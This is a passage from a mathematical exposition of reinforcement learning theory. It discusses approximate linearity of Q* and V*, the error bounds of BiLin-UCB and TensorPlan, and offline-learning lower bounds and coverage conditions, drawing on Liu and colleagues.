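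The tests on data cost more. The best-fitting candidate can have a Bellman error of up to 2η under every policy, so the tolerance R has to grow from $\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_m$ to $\sqrt{T}(\varepsilon_m + 2\eta)$ to keep it. A wrong candidate can then concentrate all of the permitted error in one batch. Repeating the elliptical potential argument with this tolerance gives a loss of at most about

$$2H\sqrt{T}\,(\varepsilon_m + 2\eta) + (4H+1)\,\eta.$$

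Larger batches reduce $\varepsilon_m$ but not $\eta$. Since $T$ is of order $dH$ up to a logarithm, the remaining loss is of order $\sqrt{d}\,H^{3/2}\eta$. With $d = H = 10$ and $T = 3{,}000$ rounds, $4H\sqrt{T}$ is about 2,200, so an error of 0.0001 in the features can reduce the total reward by 0.2, out of a maximum of 10.

This calculation is a sketch of how BiLin-UCB's proof would adapt. There seems to be no published theorem that uses approximate linearity of both functions and holds for any number of actions.

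### Larger errors can hide a hard problem

In a 2019 paper on good representations, Du, Kakade and co-authors proved that a learner can need exponentially many episodes when Q* is only approximately linear. The binary tree shows why, and it shows that the difficulty remains even when V* is also approximately linear.

With a different standard basis vector for each state-action pair, Q* in the tree is exactly linear, but this takes $2^{H+1} - 2$ coordinates. Nearly orthogonal unit vectors need far fewer. Suppose all inner products between different vectors lie between −η and η, and let the parameter at each level be the vector of the pair on the path to the reward. The predicted value is 1 for that pair and within η of the true value 0 for all others. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, there are about $e^{d\eta^2/8}$ such vectors in d dimensions, so about $5.5(H+1)/\eta^2$ features are enough.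 The same construction with one vector per state represents V* to within η.

For H = 20 and η = 0.1, about 12,000 features in each map represent Q* and V* to within 0.1, while the reward can be in any of a million places. The features do not depend on the reward's location, so the learner still has to search for it. The sketch for BiLin-UCB does not contradict this, because at this η the loss it allows exceeds the total reward. Enlarging the feature space until the fit is exact does not help, because the information gain becomes exponential.

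### TensorPlan's accuracy limit

For a fixed number of actions A, approximate linearity of V* alone is enough for a guarantee, but the approximation error η has to be tiny. TensorPlan tests a parameter vector using a product with one factor per action. Under exact linearity, the correct vector makes one factor 0, but under approximate linearity, the best-fitting vector leaves that factor at order η. The other factors can be as large as H, so the test must tolerate products of order $\eta H^{A-1}$. A wrong candidate whose A factors are all about δ/H can lose δ in value over an episode, yet its product is only $(\delta/H)^A$.

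Weisz and colleagues prove that TensorPlan comes within δ of the optimum if η is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}\Big(\frac{\delta}{12\sqrt{d}\,H^2}\Big)^A,$$

up to logarithms. Solving for δ shows that the guaranteed accuracy is about $12\sqrt{d}\,H^2\,\eta^{1/A}$. With d = H = 10, coming within 1 of the optimum requires an η of about 0.00000005 for two actions and less than $10^{-18}$ for five. This is a limit of the analysis, not a lower bound for every planner.

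The proof moves the feature error into the rewards. It constructs a slightly different MDP in which the target value function is exactly linear, and treats the original simulator as a source of the new rewards with a small error. TensorPlan already tolerates such errors. The guarantee also applies when Q* and V* are both approximately linear, because TensorPlan can ignore φ.

### What a data set has to cover

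An offline learner receives n transitions (s, a, r, s′) and cannot collect more. The pairs (s, a) come from a distribution μ that someone else chose. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, measure how well the data cover a policy π by

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\, \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{H\,\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that π visits the pair and each state belongs to only one step. If $C^\pi = 100$, every pair that π visits appears in the data at least a hundredth as often as it would in π's own episodes. Concentrability requires a bound on $C^\pi$ for all policies. Partial coverage requires one only for the optimal policy, but even this can be demanding. A coin-tossing policy follows the optimal path through the binary tree with probability $2^{-H}$, so with its data $C^{\pi^*}$ is $2^H$,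 or 1,024 for ten steps.

Realisability of Q* is not enough for offline learning, even when the data has good coverage. When BiLin-UCB selects a candidate that overestimates its policy's value, it runs that policy and discovers the error. An offline learner has to judge the candidate from existing data. It can weight the transitions to resemble another policy's episodes, but it doesn't know the right weights for the optimal policy. It can also square the errors of single transitions, but removing the resulting noise requires a condition such as Bellman completeness.

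Tkachuk and colleagues cite a stronger negative result from 2022 by Dylan Foster and co-authors. The required number of transitions can grow with the number of states, even if the data cover all policies and the learner's class contains every policy's action-value function.

### A problem where the learner knows V* and still cannot decide

Liu and colleagues use the following family of problems to prove that realisability of Q*, Bellman completeness and partial coverage are not sufficient, even together.

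| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | one of u and v | 1 with probability ½ + Δ, otherwise 0 | random state in group B |
| start | the other | 1 with probability ½, otherwise 0 | random state in group A |
| any in group A | only one | 0 | $s_A$ |
| any in group B | only one | 0 | $s_B$ |
| $s_A$ | z | 0 | end |
| $s_A$ | x and y | 1 for one, −2 for the other | end |
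| $s_B$ | z | 1 | end |
| $s_B$ | x and y | 0 for one, −2 for the other | end |

The data come from a policy that chooses u or v with equal probability and always plays z at the end. The optimal policy goes to group B and plays z, so the data cover it with $C^{\pi^*} = 2$. But the learner does not know whether u or v leads to group B. At $s_A$ it cannot safely earn the reward of 1, because the data contain no plays of x or y and a wrong guess loses 2.

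The learner can find the right first action by comparing the rewards of u and v, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples. It can also look for an intermediate state that appears both after u or v in one transition and before $s_A$ or $s_B$ in another. With S states, such a match is unlikely before about $\sqrt{S}$ samples. If neither method succeeds, the learner loses about ½ on average, however small Δ is. To reduce the loss to ε, Liu and colleagues make the hard part of the problem occur with probability 4ε, which gives a lower bound of order

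$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\min\Big(\sqrt{S},\ \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\Big).$$

Whole episodes would reveal where u and v lead. A longer version of the problem prevents this by adding about H intermediate steps, and the data-collecting policy mixes the two groups with probability ½ at each of them. The number of episodes needed is then at least of order $\min(2^H, \sqrt{S}, 1/\Delta^2)/\varepsilon$, divided by a polynomial in H.

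The table also shows that every problem in the basic family has the same V*, which is 3/2 + Δ at the start and 1 everywhere else. A single state feature therefore represents V* exactly, and the learner knows its weight in advance. At each step, Q* is one of at most two functions, so two action features represent it. With the rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, these problems fit the full linear Q*/V* model with three features, and knowing V* is not enough to choose the best actions.

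Liu and colleagues also cite a positive result by Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra, who showed that partial coverage is enough when the class of all linear functions is Bellman complete. The family above does not satisfy that condition, because its four candidate functions are complete as a class but their linear combinations are not. For example, the average of the two possible functions at the last step has a maximum of 0 at $s_A$ and 1 at $s_B$, so its Bellman update differs between groups A and B, whose states all have the same features.

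### An exponential bound with a constant gap

The first family becomes easy when Δ is large. Liu and colleagues rule out a general guarantee for large Δ too, using a linear Q*/V* model in which φ and ψ each have two coordinates. They start from a policy-evaluation problem by Zeyu Jia and co-authors. In that problem, the learner has two candidate functions for the value of always playing action 1 and needs about $2^H$ transitions to tell which is right, even though the data cover every policy up to a factor of order $H^3$.

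Liu and colleagues turn this into a decision problem. They subtract 10 from every reward of action 2, so that action 1 is optimal at every original state. They then add a starting state with two actions. One leads into the original problem, and the other gives a reward equal to the average of that problem's values under the two candidates. The better action depends on which candidate is right, and the two actions differ in value by 1/30. A learner that comes within 1/60 of the optimum therefore still needs about $2^H$ transitions.

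The coordinates of φ are the two candidates for Q*, and the coordinates of ψ are their maxima over actions. Both candidates are then consistent at every state. The same construction works for any known class of N functions that contains Q*, and gives a linear Q*/V* model with N coordinates in each map. Linearity of V* therefore adds no information when the learner only has to choose among a few candidates for Q*.

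### Conditions that make offline learning possible

Liu and colleagues separate the difficulty of estimating Q* from that of choosing a policy while several candidates remain. Their bound has the form

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \text{decision complexity} + \gamma \cdot \text{estimation error},$$

where γ > 0 is a tuning parameter. The estimation error is the largest squared Bellman error, averaged over the optimal policy's episodes, among the candidates that the data have not excluded. The decision complexity measures how much the learner's policy can lose in the worst plausible MDP, after a deduction that is larger when the remaining candidates fit that MDP badly.

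Offline learners usually act on pessimistic values, but choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted value can be a mistake. Suppose one candidate assigns 1 to action x and 0 to action y, and another assigns 0.49 and 0.51. The second has the lower predicted value, 0.51 against 1, and following it means playing y, which loses 1 if the first candidate is right. Playing x loses at most 0.02, whichever of the two is right. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues compares policies by their largest possible loss and can also randomise between them, but the exact optimisation is hard to compute.

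Three conditions keep the decision complexity small.

- **A suboptimality gap.** If Q* has gap Δ, the complexity is at most $H^2/(2\gamma\Delta^2)$ plus γ times the estimation error.
- **Regularisation.** The objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With completeness or known weights, the number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where earlier work had $1/\varepsilon^4$. The loss in the new bound includes the penalty.
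- **Curved action sets.** With continuous actions, moving a distance r from the best action in feature space must cost at least a multiple of $r^\beta$. Action values must also vary smoothly with the features under every policy. For a ball of actions β = 2, and the bounds give about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples under completeness.

The estimation error is small under any of three other conditions, and each works with each of the conditions above. With Bellman completeness, it is of order $C^{\pi^*} H^3 \ln N/n$, where N now measures the size of the function classes. Combining this with a gap and choosing the best γ gives about

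$$\frac{C^{\pi^*} H^5 \ln N}{\Delta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. If the learner doesn't know Δ when it sets γ, the same calculation gives Δ⁴ in place of Δ². Completeness can be replaced by a known class of weight functions that contains the ratio between the optimal policy's visits and the data. The estimation error again falls as 1/n.

The remaining condition is low Q-type Bellman rank, which every linear Q*/V* model satisfies. It requires a different kind of data. Each sample comes from first drawing a policy at random and then drawing two independent transitions from that policy. The product of a candidate's two errors is then an unbiased estimate of its squared average error, which BiLin-UCB obtains from batches. The policies must also cover the optimal policy's average feature vector $x^*$, in the sense that

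$$\underline{C} = x^{*\top}\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\,x^*$$

is small, where Σ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the sampled policies and † denotes the pseudoinverse. This is the offline counterpart of the factor in BiLin-UCB's proof that measures how new a direction is. With a known gap, the bounds combine to about $\underline{C}^2 H^8 \ln N/(\Delta^4\varepsilon^4)$ samples.

Both requirements are necessary for a polynomial guarantee. The problem with the 1/30 gap remains exponentially hard if the learner gets pairs of transitions without coverage of $x^*$, or coverage of $x^*$ with only one transition per policy.

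| What holds for the values | What the data provide | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Q* and V* linear, constant gap | coverage of all policies | exponential in H |
| Q* and V* linear, gap | two transitions per sampled policy, coverage of $x^*$ | polynomial |
| general class with Q*, complete | coverage of all policies | polynomial |
| general class with Q*, complete | coverage of the optimal policy | not polynomial in general |
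| general class with Q*, complete, gap | coverage of the optimal policy | polynomial |
| linear functions complete | coverage of the optimal policy | polynomial |
| every $Q^\pi$ in a general class | coverage of all policies | can grow with the number of states |
| every $Q^\pi$ linear | whole episodes, coverage of all policies | polynomial |

### Whether knowing ψ helps offline

The exponential lower bound proves that offline learning is not possible with ordinary coverage, even when ψ is known and V* is linear. Knowing ψ and having a linear V* do help when the data contain pairs of transitions from suitable policies. The Bellman error then has a bilinear form because V* is linear, so the data need to cover only one average feature vector instead of every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits.

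ψ plausibly also reduces the data needed under completeness or with known weights, because consistency can exclude candidates before the learner looks at the data, which would lower ln N. But the bounds of Liu and colleagues for those cases do not use ψ or show that it improves the rate.

Less is known when the features are inexact and the data are fixed. Steier lists this combination as an open problem because current bounds do not sharply describe how errors from the features, the finite sample and poor coverage interact. Tkachuk and colleagues say that their guarantees for recorded episodes extend, with minor changes to the proofs, to the case where every policy has approximately linear values. The offline bounds above do not directly apply to approximately linear Q* and V*, since they assume that the candidate class contains Q* exactly.
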